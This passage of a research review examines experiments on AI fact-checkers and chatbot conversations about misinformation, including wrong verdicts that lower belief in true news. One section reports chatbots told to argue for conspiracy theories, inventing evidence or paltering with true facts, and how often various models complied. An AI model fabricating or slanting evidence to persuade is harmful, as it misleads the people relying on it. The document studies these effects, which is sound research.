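The dates explain much of this. All the true headlines appeared between 16 August and 3 September 2022, and the model's training data ended in 2021, so it could not have known about them. Recognizing the false headlines took little knowledge, since many came from satire sites. ChatGPT rejected a story about Donald Trump threatening to sue the founding fathers by pointing out that they were dead. A checker that doubts anything unfamiliar will do well on such headlines but be of little use on real news.

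In the belief group, people in the control condition had a discernment of about 39 points, meaning they were right about 70% of the time. The researchers had predicted that ChatGPT's checks would raise discernment, but it was 4.5 points lower among people who saw the checks under every headline and 0.3 points lower among those who could choose whether to see them. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the differences in the sharing group were all under one point. Human checks raised discernment by 18 points for belief and 9 for sharing.

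For people who saw every check, the effect was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 0.9. The experiment therefore comes close to ruling out any worthwhile benefit from these particular checks, but does not rule out sizeable harm.

### Where the points went

DeVerna and colleagues then split the results by verdict, an analysis they had not planned. When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in the headline fell by 12.75 points. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9.12 points. Both effects are causal, because the researchers had randomly assigned people to see the checks or not.

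The paper's supplement repeats this analysis with adjustments for age and education, and the figures differ slightly. These adjusted figures can be used to calculate how much each kind of verdict raised or lowered discernment. Each contribution in the table is the change in belief, weighted by the number of headlines out of 20, with the sign reversed for false headlines.

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief (points) | Contribution to discernment (points) |
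|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| True | False | 4 | −12.0 | −2.4 |
| False | False | 18 | +2.9 | −2.6 |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.8 | −1.0 |

The contributions add up to the 4.5 points that people lost. The fourth row is surprising because the 18 correct "false" verdicts should have been the checker's main benefit, but belief in those headlines did not fall. (The small rise is significant in this analysis but not in the main one, so the researchers left it out of the paper's main text.) If these verdicts had lowered belief by 12 points, as the wrong ones did, discernment would have risen by about 9 points overall.

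Part of the explanation may be that most people had already rejected headlines like these, and the few who still believed them were hard to move. The human checks did little better, lowering belief in false headlines by only about 2.4 points. Nearly all their benefit came from true headlines, where belief rose by 15.6 points.

The attention test may also have contributed. The researchers told participants in advance that they would see a headline claiming the sky is yellow and should answer "Yes" to it. In most conditions more than half of the recruits failed and were excluded from the analysis, but anyone who clicked "Yes" to everything would have passed. If such people made up a fair share of those who remained, they would have gone on "believing" the satire whatever anyone wrote underneath it, which would also have diluted the effects of both kinds of check.

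### People who chose to look

In one of the paper's conditions, people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answer. Those who looked believed false headlines 29 points more often than those who did not, even when ChatGPT had correctly called them false. In the sharing group, those who looked were between 29 and 39 points more willing to share, regardless of the headline or verdict.

These comparisons can't show the effect of the checks, because people chose when to open them. Someone who already believes a headline may open the check hoping for confirmation. About half of the participants opened nearly every check and the other half opened only a few, so the comparison is largely between two kinds of people. The offer of help was also a yes-or-no question, so anyone inclined to click "Yes" would both open the check and report believing the headline.

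The random assignment makes it possible to test whether opening the check caused the difference in belief. People in the belief group opened the check for 54% of headlines. If opening it had raised belief in false headlines by 29 points, belief in this group should have been about 16 points higher than in the control condition. It was about half a point higher, so most of the 29 points must reflect who chose to open the check.

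People who chose to see ChatGPT's fact checks were 17 percentage points less likely to believe true headlines that it had labeled false. People who were shown the checks without a choice also believed these headlines less, which gives the difference experimental support.

### Accuracy or authorship

The human fact-checks were right every time, while ChatGPT gave the correct verdict on 21 of 40 headlines. Participants also didn't know that a person had written the human checks, since the instructions described them only as "fact-checking information". The ChatGPT groups knew theirs came from ChatGPT and had read an introduction warning that it might be inaccurate. Because of these differences, the results don't establish that people trust human fact-checkers more than machines.

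Accuracy explains much of the gap, because nearly all of the gain from human checks came from confirming true headlines, and ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20. But even on those three, ChatGPT raised belief by only 4.8 points. If it had confirmed all 20 with the same effect, and nothing else had changed, discernment would have risen by about one point instead of 18. Three headlines are too few to rely on, but the result suggests that something besides the verdict also mattered.

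The wording is a plausible explanation. Every human check began with a plain statement that the claim was true or false, described the publisher as trustworthy or unreliable, and gave a few supporting details. ChatGPT's reply to a true headline about a speech by Joe Biden began "It is possible that President Biden has made statements" and then recommended checking credible sources. The researchers classed that reply as "true", but a reader could easily have missed that it confirmed the headline.

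Timing may have inflated the effect of the human checks. The researchers added this condition at the request of the paper's reviewers and ran it between March and June 2024, a year after the rest, but compared it with a control group from 2023. The 2024 participants had had an extra year to hear about stories such as Trump's promise to pardon people convicted over the Capitol riot.

The human checks also differed from most of what professional fact-checkers publish. One of the researchers wrote the checks for the true headlines, because the project that supplied the others had none. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites figures showing that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes' reach a verdict of true or mostly true. It also cites a meta-analysis of 67 articles in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news. Confirming true stories is therefore useful,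 but human fact-checkers seldom do it, so the 18-point gain is better evidence of what such checks might achieve than of the value of existing human fact-checking.

Experiments that vary only the stated author are a better test of authorship, and most find that it matters little. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments, with 3,978 participants in total, that described fact checks as either human-made or AI-assisted. The checks improved discernment even among people who thought AI was involved and did not particularly like AI.

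Results for other kinds of message are similar. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written arguments about policy moved people's support by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. The effects of messages labelled as AI-written and those labelled as human-written differed by about one point, which was not significant, although roughly nine in ten participants believed the label they saw. In an experiment on news credibility, an AI's rating influenced people more than an expert's, though this came from an exploratory analysis (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*). In contrast, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a study of conversations, concludes that chatbots work despite people perceiving them as AI.

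These averages may hide opposing reactions. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 291 US adults in which trust in a fact-checker depended on two beliefs about machines: that they are more objective and precise than people, and that they lack human judgement. Psychologists call such mental shortcuts *machine heuristics*. The second belief was more common when the system was described as weighing evidence, which is also how current chatbots are presented.

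### What an "unsure" verdict does

The much-discussed 9-point rise in belief after an "unsure" verdict comes from just two headlines. One alleged that a group called Blacks 4 Trump had used blackface to pretend it had Black members. The other was about a Trump voter who wanted Taco Bell shut down for being too Mexican. Belief barely changed for the 13 true headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about, so an "unsure" verdict does not seem to raise belief in every headline.

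The replies may have made these two stories more plausible. ChatGPT wrote that "an individual with racist views" might well want such a restaurant closed, which gave a reader who had taken the headline for a joke a reason to think it could have happened. This is a risk when a model can't verify a story but can still produce an explanation of how it might be true.

Contrast with the other verdicts may also have raised belief in the false headlines that ChatGPT didn't dismiss. Readers had seen it dismiss most of the false headlines as unlikely, so a reply that didn't could look like a mild endorsement. This would resemble the implied truth effect. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* recounts that Pennycook and colleagues could counter that effect by marking true headlines as "verified", so that readers no longer had to guess what a missing warning meant. ChatGPT's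 three weak confirmations are very unlikely to have done the same. But contrast should also have raised belief in the 13 true headlines. The wording therefore seems the better explanation, even though more people believed the true headlines to begin with, which left less room for a rise.

Other research finds the opposite effect. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Park and colleagues in which people tended to take uncertain fact checks to mean "false", and He and colleagues found that "Unverifiable" verdicts mostly lowered trust. The difference may come from the format. He and colleagues' chatbot began its answer with the word "Unverifiable", whereas people who read ChatGPT's fact checks saw a hedged paragraph that only the researchers had labelled "unsure".

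ChatGPT also expressed uncertainty about headlines that it did not easily dismiss, so its uncertainty was confounded with the headlines' content. To avoid this problem, Warren and colleagues chose which claims would get right and wrong verdicts, and separately varied whether the AI's stated certainty was high or low.

Forcing the model to choose between true and false would not have helped. When DeVerna and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT 3.5 in 2024, it labeled 13 of the 20 true headlines false. Given how people reacted to the four true headlines it had mislabeled earlier, this version would probably have done more damage than the one that was not forced to choose.

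### Convincing wrong explanations

A verdict with reasons can do more harm than one without if the reasons are convincing enough that people don't check it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 80 crowdworkers judge claims using either a language model's explanations or search results. People who read the explanations were about as accurate as those who used search, and faster, but they relied too much on the explanations when they were wrong.

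The researchers then had the model explain both why the claim might be true and why it might be false. This reduced over-reliance, but people still did no better than with search results alone. In terms of the simple model, the two-sided version lowered *b* (following wrong verdicts). It probably also lowered *a* (following right ones), since equally fluent arguments for both answers give a reader little of the help that a correct verdict would.

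Showing search results and an explanation together was no better than showing search results alone. People may have followed bad explanations instead of checking them against the results, much as Skitka's students often followed a faulty aid despite having accurate gauges next to it. The models tested dated from 2023 or early 2024. Current models are wrong less often, but their explanations are also more persuasive, so their remaining errors may be harder to spot.

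### AI labels among Republicans

Political misinformation is a hard case for human fact-checkers because many Republicans consider them biased. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, tested whether AI labels avoid this problem. She recruited 1,450 Republicans and showed them a simulated social media feed. The posts were invented, but they endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Each post carried either no label or a fact-checking label from an AI system, Community Notes or an independent fact-checker. (Community Notes is the system on X in which users write notes on posts and other users rate them.)

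The experiment measured engagement, defined as reacting to, reposting or commenting on a post. Participants engaged with 57.5% of unlabelled posts, and fact-checking labels lowered engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points. AI labels reduced engagement most, and reliably more than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect. The result for Community Notes depended on the method of analysis. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased, and Chae and Tewksbury found that knowing about AI's role sometimes reduced the bias Republicans saw in fact checks.

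The labels had a real but small effect. Engagement fell by 1.8 points from 57.5, so about 31 of every 32 engagements would have happened anyway. This figure is for all the labels together, and AI labels did better than the average. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of belief, because people comment on posts they disagree with. The main analysis excluded people who never engaged with anything, so it describes the more active users.

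University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite finding. Guohou Shan, Jason Thatcher and Sunil Wattal showed 370 social media users in the United States and Britain posts that were checked by an AI system, checked by a person or left unchecked. AI checks lowered belief in false news more than human checks did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and paid more attention to the reputation of the news source.

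The two studies measured different things, and the second used news from 2020 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed. Attitudes may have changed since. Hegemann notes that in a 2020 study, AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information. Her own sample contained no Democrats, so it can't show whether Republicans respond to AI labels more strongly than other people do. Human labels did not work better than AI labels in either study, for people on either side of politics.

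### When a correct verdict contradicts a belief

The verdict in these experiments often competes with what people already think about the subject. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* with one false claim, that falling gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to a 50-year low. All participants then saw an automated fact-checker's correction explaining that gun ownership had not changed.

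In the first study, 302 people estimated beforehand how accurate such a system would be. Their estimates averaged 70% but varied widely. After the correction, liberals and supporters of gun control still believed the claim more than others did. People's general trust in AI predicted how reliable they thought the checker was, but not whether they still believed the claim.

A second study with 1,072 people described the system as either 67% or 97% accurate. People who read the higher figure believed the false claim less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and their politics made less difference to their belief. This may be because "67% accurate" gives people a respectable reason to ignore a correction they dislike. Everyone saw a correction, so the studies can't show how much it lowered belief. The correction was also always right, and a high accuracy figure would presumably make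 a wrong one more convincing too.

### Whether the null result still holds

DeVerna told PsyPost that the version of ChatGPT in his experiment was "now outdated" and that results might differ with other models or in more interactive settings (Dolan, 2025, *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*). No one seems to have published a direct repeat of the experiment with fixed verdicts from a current model.

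The nearest comparison is He and colleagues' study, in which a live chatbot did help people judge headlines. They suggest three reasons for the difference. Their chatbot was built for fact-checking and could search, their headlines were all recent, and their participants could talk to the chatbot instead of reading a screenshot. Search is probably the most important, because it directly addresses ChatGPT's failure to confirm the 13 true headlines. But He and colleagues changed all of these things at once, so their result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from better verdicts and how much from conversation.

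Chae and Tewksbury's participants only read fact checks and still became more discerning, so the null result looks like a consequence of what ChatGPT 3.5 wrote about these 40 headlines. It is poor evidence about a checker that can confirm true stories. The harm from wrong verdicts is better supported, since a study by He and colleagues also found it with a much newer model.

People also often keep their first opinion, an obstacle that more accurate verdicts would not remove. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets in which people made decisions with an AI's advice, including the belief data from DeVerna and colleagues' experiment. The others cover tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the advice contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong.

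These are estimates of *a* and *b*, though not for fact-checking in particular. Correct advice contradicted people in 21% of all cases and raised their accuracy by about 7 points, while wrong advice contradicted them in 13% and lowered it by just under 3. People were somewhat selective and the advice helped on balance, but they rejected two-thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them. Berger and colleagues found that an independent second person, asked to settle the same kind of disagreement, sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of the cases where it was wrong.

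## Experiments in which people talk with a chatbot

People who talk with a chatbot can explain why they doubt its answer and get a reply to that particular doubt, which they can't do with a prepared fact check. Experiments show that these conversations can weaken even firmly held beliefs, sometimes for months, but people's beliefs also change nearly as much when the chatbot is wrong.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

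*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Many psychologists thought that facts rarely dislodge such beliefs, because they meet some psychological need, but the researchers suspected that earlier corrections had been too generic. Participants described the theory and the evidence that convinced them, and the researchers instructed the model to answer that evidence respectfully and persuasively. In comments carried by Neuroscience News, Costello described the replies as page-long and highly detailed. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the average conversation took less than eight and a half minutes.

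Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the drop lasted at least two months. The drop is relative to the starting belief, so a typical person who began at 80 on a 100-point scale would end at about 64. A little over a quarter of participants became uncertain about their theory, but most still believed it. Beliefs hardly changed in a control group that talked to the model about something unrelated.

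A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The study therefore shows how people respond to an accurate chatbot, but can't show whether they would resist false claims.

The same three researchers then tested which part of the conversation reduced belief. *Just the facts* reports an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation, most of which still reduced belief. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, describe the important exception, which is that the effect disappeared when the model was told to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. Whether people know they are talking to an AI seems to matter less. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people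 in which belief fell even when people thought the AI was a human.

Facts probably have less effect on some beliefs than on others. The psychologist Kerem Oktar told Nautilus that some beliefs tie people to their family, religion or party, and that information does not reduce the social harm of giving up such a belief. Other people think a subject is too complex for anyone to know the truth, which lets them discount any evidence. Costello accepted that a conversation with ChatGPT won't always persuade true believers.

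### Chatbots that argue for a conspiracy theory

If chatbots persuade people through facts, they might be expected to persuade less when they argue for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), which covers four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. In all but the third experiment, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. An automated fact check rated about nine in ten of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

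The table gives the average change in belief, in points, for six versions of the chatbot. The last column gives the share of supporting claims that the automated check rated false when the chatbot argued for the theory.

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
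| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two rows, the chatbot was about as persuasive when arguing for a conspiracy theory as when arguing against one. OpenAI's standard safeguards made no difference, since the ordinary GPT-4o tried to argue for the theory in 97% of conversations. The newer models in the last three rows changed people's beliefs more, possibly in part because they wrote about twice as much per conversation as GPT-4o.

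In the first experiment, the chatbot moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against the theory, but only 7% when it argued for it. The misleading chatbot mostly convinced people that the theory might have some truth to it, while the accurate one led a minority to abandon it almost completely.

In the first two experiments, people rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative, and found the chatbot less adversarial. A pooled analysis late in the paper gives the opposite result, which conflicts with the figures for the separate experiments. In the first experiment, people's trust in AI also rose more after talking with the misleading chatbot. Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a chatbot that agreed with the theory was probably more pleasant to talk to.

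The experiments had no group that skipped the persuasive conversation, because Costello and colleagues relied on earlier findings that people in such groups hardly change. Random assignment gives strong support for the difference between the two chatbots, which was about 26 points in the first experiment. But estimates of how much the misleading chatbot raised ratings and the accurate one lowered them depend on the assumption that ratings would otherwise have stayed the same. If ratings had been going to rise by 2 points anyway, the misleading chatbot would have raised them by 11.6 points, which is still substantial harm, and the accurate one would have lowered them by 14.1.

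### What limited the harm

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced how much it raised belief in conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, but left it about as able to argue against them. Part of the reduction came from the model failing to support the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to, often because it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing the other way. In the conversations where it failed, belief fell by 14 points.

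When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard version's effect, mostly by using true statements in a misleading way, which Costello and colleagues call *paltering*. For example, a chatbot can mention a real secret programme, leave out what it was for, and let the reader draw the wrong conclusion. Checking individual claims therefore gives people only limited protection. In the most accurate quarter of the standard GPT-4o's conversations in favour of a theory, belief still rose by 11.5 points. Among the newer models, Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini but moved people further towards the theory.

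In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations where the researchers told it to. It argued against the theory in most of the rest, so belief fell by 14 points. The models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied between 88% and 97% of the time. A company can therefore build a capable model that mostly refuses such instructions, although most companies had not done so at the time of the test. An instruction to be accurate is weaker protection, because anyone who wants to mislead people can leave it out.

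Corrections also worked well. In the first experiment, the researchers told the misled participants that the chatbot might have used false information, and a second chatbot then rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came within minutes, with a clear admission that the first chatbot had misled them, and the second chatbot had the whole earlier conversation to work from. People misled by a chatbot at home would usually get none of this, and the experiments do not show how long an uncorrected belief lasts.

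In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for it, that share rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may become more open to a theory without wanting to be seen promoting it.

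In the pooled data, people who said they trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the chatbot pushed them, while frequent users of AI moved less. Political views made no reliable difference. In the simple model, general trust in AI seems to raise both *a* and *b* without making people better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

### Right and wrong verdicts on headlines

When people ask a chatbot about a news story, an unintended error is a more common risk than a chatbot that someone has instructed to mislead them. He et al. studied such errors with their GPT-5.1 chatbots in two experiments with 705 US adults. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. They had to exchange at least one message about each headline and could continue for as long as they liked.

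One chatbot searched only left-leaning news outlets and the other only right-leaning ones, and the researchers told each to reflect the matching political outlook. The 412 people in the first experiment used one chatbot for four headlines and the other for the remaining four. The 293 people in the second experiment chose one chatbot and used it throughout.

Both chatbots were fairly accurate. The left-leaning one correctly labelled 88–91% of true headlines and 90–91% of false ones, compared with 80–86% and 85–91% for the right-leaning one. The table shows the average change in trust after each kind of verdict.

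| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" (right) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | "False" (right) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "True" (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

The chatbots helped people overall because they were right most of the time. But a wrong verdict on a true headline hurt as much as a correct one helped. It moved the person's rating about a quarter of the scale in the wrong direction.

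### Whether people noticed the mistakes

Readers see the verdict without knowing whether the headline is true, so the fairest test compares their reactions to the same verdict when it is right and when it is wrong. In the first experiment, a verdict of "True" raised trust by 0.93 points when it was right and 0.45 when it was wrong, so people somewhat resisted being told that a false story was true. A verdict of "False" lowered trust by 0.78 points when it was right and 0.96 when it was wrong, so people showed no sign of resisting when the chatbot called a true story false. The second experiment shows the same pattern.

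Starting positions could explain part of this. People trusted true headlines more to begin with, which left more room for trust to fall and less for it to rise. The weight-on-advice measure from Logg and colleagues' research can adjust for this, by dividing the distance people moved by the distance they could have moved. He and colleagues do not state the average starting ratings in the text of their paper, so suppose for illustration that they were 3.3 for true headlines and 2.7 for false ones. In the first experiment, people would then have given these weights to the verdicts:

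| Verdict | Weight when right | Weight when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | 0.93 / 1.7 = 0.55 | 0.45 / 2.3 = 0.20 |
| "False" | 0.78 / 1.7 = 0.46 | 0.96 / 2.3 = 0.42 |

On these assumptions, people gave a "True" verdict much less weight when it was wrong than when it was right, but gave a "False" verdict almost the same weight whether it was right or wrong. People therefore seem least able to resist wrong "False" verdicts, which accuracy tests miss if they use only false claims.

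Averaged over both kinds of headline, people moved 82% as far after a wrong verdict as after a right one in the first experiment, and 66% as far in the second. If these figures are a rough guide to *b*/*a*, then *a*/*b* was between 1.2 and 1.5. That is more than enough when the checker is right nearly nine times in ten, but not when it is right 60% of the time. Under the simple model, a person who is right 70% of the time alone would then need a ratio of about 1.56.

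One weakness of this comparison is that the chatbots' mistakes were not assigned at random. The chatbots gave very consistent verdicts on the same headline, so the wrong verdicts must come from a fairly small set of headlines, which may have been unusually hard to judge. The false stories that a chatbot accepted may also have come with little evidence, and some readers may have noticed that. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give some people the right verdict and others the wrong verdict on the same headline.

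### "Unverifiable" and political slant

In the first experiment, "Unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points, about two-thirds as much as a wrong "False" did. It lowered trust in false headlines by 0.49, so on average it made people slightly worse at separating true from false. In the second experiment, it raised trust in true headlines a little and lowered trust in false ones by 0.66, so it made people better at separating the two. Not all these changes were statistically significant, and nothing in the design clearly explains why the results differed. The safest conclusion is that people don't reliably treat "Unverifiable" as a reason to keep their first opinion.

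People mostly noticed the chatbot's political slant, and in the second experiment 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. But the slant had little effect on whether they followed its verdicts. The main exception was that a correct "True" verdict on a headline that did not fit a person's politics raised trust in it less if the person also saw the chatbot as politically distant. This distance made no difference for false headlines.

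Participants had seen a list of the outlets each chatbot used but received no explicit warning of bias. Both chatbots gave mostly accurate verdicts, so the result doesn't show that people would tolerate a chatbot whose slant often made its verdicts wrong.

### Changing one's mind or giving the expected answer

The study by He and colleagues had no group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot. They call the participants' own first ratings the control condition, but people may change a rating the second time simply because they have had more time to think. This can't easily explain the main result, however, because extra time would have had to raise trust in some true headlines and lower it in others, matching the chatbot's verdicts.

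A *demand effect*, in which participants guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly, is harder to rule out. In this experiment, people gave a rating, had to consult a fact-checker, and then saw the same rating scale again. Many may have concluded that they were supposed to move towards the verdict. They would then follow wrong verdicts as readily as right ones, because they would be responding to the task rather than the evidence.

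Costello and colleagues argue that demand effects are not a serious problem in online experiments. They note that people who talked to the misleading chatbot reported more belief in the theory but were hardly more willing to share it. If participants had only been trying to please the researchers, both answers should have changed. This is some evidence against demand effects. However, people may be willing to please researchers in a private rating but not by saying that they would post a conspiracy theory in public.

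The two-month follow-up in the 2024 conspiracy study is better evidence, because participants' belief was still lower at a point when they had less reason to remember what answer the researchers had wanted. The ChatGPT experiment by DeVerna and colleagues also shows that people don't automatically follow a verdict on the screen, although its participants rated each headline only once and so were under less pressure to show a change. The study by He and colleagues had no follow-up. Its figures are good evidence that people respond immediately to right and wrong verdicts, but the lasting effect on belief could be much smaller.

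### Chatting compared with reading

Reading the facts on a page might work just as well as a conversation, and none of these experiments rules that out. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. The study, led from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), surveyed 5,432 registered US voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. It tested *prebunking*, or refuting a false claim before people encounter it.

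The researchers randomly assigned about nine in ten participants to a chatbot and the rest to an article. GPT-4o wrote the material for both formats, which contained the same core facts. Within each format, some people received a refutation of rumours about either non-citizen voters or inaccurate voter rolls. Others received neutral material about making a voting plan and the voting rights of people with felony convictions. Everyone then read two published articles that spread the rumours, and rated their agreement with the rumours from 0 to 10.

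With both formats combined, prebunking lowered agreement by 0.32 points. About a week later, after the election, the effect was 0.20 points. After seeing the articles, people who had read neutral material agreed with the rumours slightly more, while those who had received the refutation agreed slightly less. The effect equals about 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is small compared with the shifts of 12 points or more in the conspiracy experiments. However, the material was less personal, and many participants had never believed the rumours.

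The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would work better than the article. For the rumours, the estimates point the other way:

| Outcome, immediately afterwards | Article | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the refuted rumours | −0.61 | −0.27 |
| Agreement with rumours on the other topic | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | 0.00 | +0.16 |

The difference between the chatbot and the article in their effect on belief in the refuted rumours was just short of statistical significance in the researchers' weighted analysis. The article group had only 624 people, so its estimates are imprecise. The chatbot did better on confidence in the vote count, but that difference isn't established either. The results don't support the idea that a chatbot is much better than an article at reducing belief in rumours, and an article costs less to provide.

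About 31% of the people assigned to the chatbot sent fewer than three messages, so they may have missed most of the refutation. If those people gained nothing, the effect among the others would be about 0.39 points, which is still below the estimate for the article. Low engagement may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. It would also be a problem outside an experiment, because people have to take part in the conversation for it to work.

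The chatbot that Linegar and colleagues built also followed a script. It introduced the rumours in a fixed order, presented the prepared facts and answered questions along the way. In the 2024 conspiracy study, by contrast, participants first gave their own reasons and the model answered those. A conversation may be most useful for finding out which fact a particular person needs, so it adds little if everyone needs the same one. Researchers could test this properly by comparing a tailored conversation with a single page that answers the reader's stated reasons.

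### A month of practice with a chatbot

A chatbot that corrects one false belief may also teach people to recognise the next falsehood alone, or it may make them less careful. To find out which, Rani and colleagues followed 67 people from the United States and Britain for a month. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, each person judged whether four headline-image pairs were real or fake, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot, and judged them again. They then judged new pairs without help. Half the pairs were real news and the other half were AI-generated.

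With the chatbot, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. People who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one in 81% of conversations, compared with 34% of cases in the datasets that Berger and colleagues combined. But the researchers had tested 55 items beforehand and removed the 6 that the chatbot got wrong, so the 21-point gain reflects advice from a checker that is essentially always right.

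After each conversation, people judged new pairs alone. Their accuracy on these pairs was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run. They relate this to a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using an AI tool.

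The study had no comparison group that did the same task for a month without a chatbot, so the decline could have causes unrelated to AI. The unaided test came at the end of a 40-minute session, when people were tired, and by the third session they may also have been bored. A tired person who stops looking for odd shadows or distorted hands will accept more fake images as real. That would lower accuracy on fake items and leave accuracy on real ones about the same, which is the pattern the researchers found.

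The test at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill, because people were fresh and had not used the chatbot for two weeks. Accuracy on this test was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the drop was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7). The difference between the two tests suggests that people largely recovered between sessions, which fits tiredness or short-lived reliance on the chatbot better than a lasting loss of skill. Rani and colleagues also mention fatigue as a possible cause.

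The interval leaves little room for improvement over the month, but even that finding is uncertain without a comparison group. If boredom alone would have lowered scores by 10 points, people who lost only 7 might have learned something from the chatbot.

The researchers classed 18 of the 67 participants as people who started out sceptical and came to feel that the AI had taught them to spot fakes. The study's categories are rough, though. The paper uses the same remarks by one participant to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

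The way a chatbot talks might affect whether people learn. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to judge fake items better on their own afterwards, though they did not give better answers during the conversation. This is only a correlation, and the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, so a few would probably look important by chance. The chatbot may also have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task, since guiding questions correlated most strongly with people's accuracy before the conversation.

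### Lasting beliefs and lasting skill

The two-month result from the 2024 conspiracy study is compatible with the unaided tests by Rani and colleagues, because the former concerns beliefs people had discussed with the chatbot, while the latter used items participants had never seen. A person who learns why a particular photograph is fake can remember that for months and still fall for the next one. In the simple model, a remembered correction makes a person right about one claim, while a skill would raise *p*, their accuracy on claims in general.

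The 2024 conversations also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed. The election material lowered agreement with rumours on the other topic by about half a point, and this effect persisted after the election. People may have learned something general about the errors in such claims, or they may only have become more suspicious of anything that resembled the claims they had just seen refuted. The election experiment can't show which happened, because it presented all the rumours as false claims to resist. Finding out would require testing people on new claims, some true and some false, and comparing them with a group that had practised without a chatbot.

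Even a small loss of skill would matter, because people check only some of what they read. In week 4 of the month-long study, participants using the chatbot were about 19 points more accurate than they had been unaided in week 0. If the 6.8-point fall in unaided accuracy at the start of sessions was real and the chatbot caused it, a person would gain about 19 points on the claims they checked with the chatbot and lose about 7 on the rest. They would then have to check about a quarter of all the claims they met to be as accurate overall as they were in week 0.

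## Experiments on how an AI answer is presented

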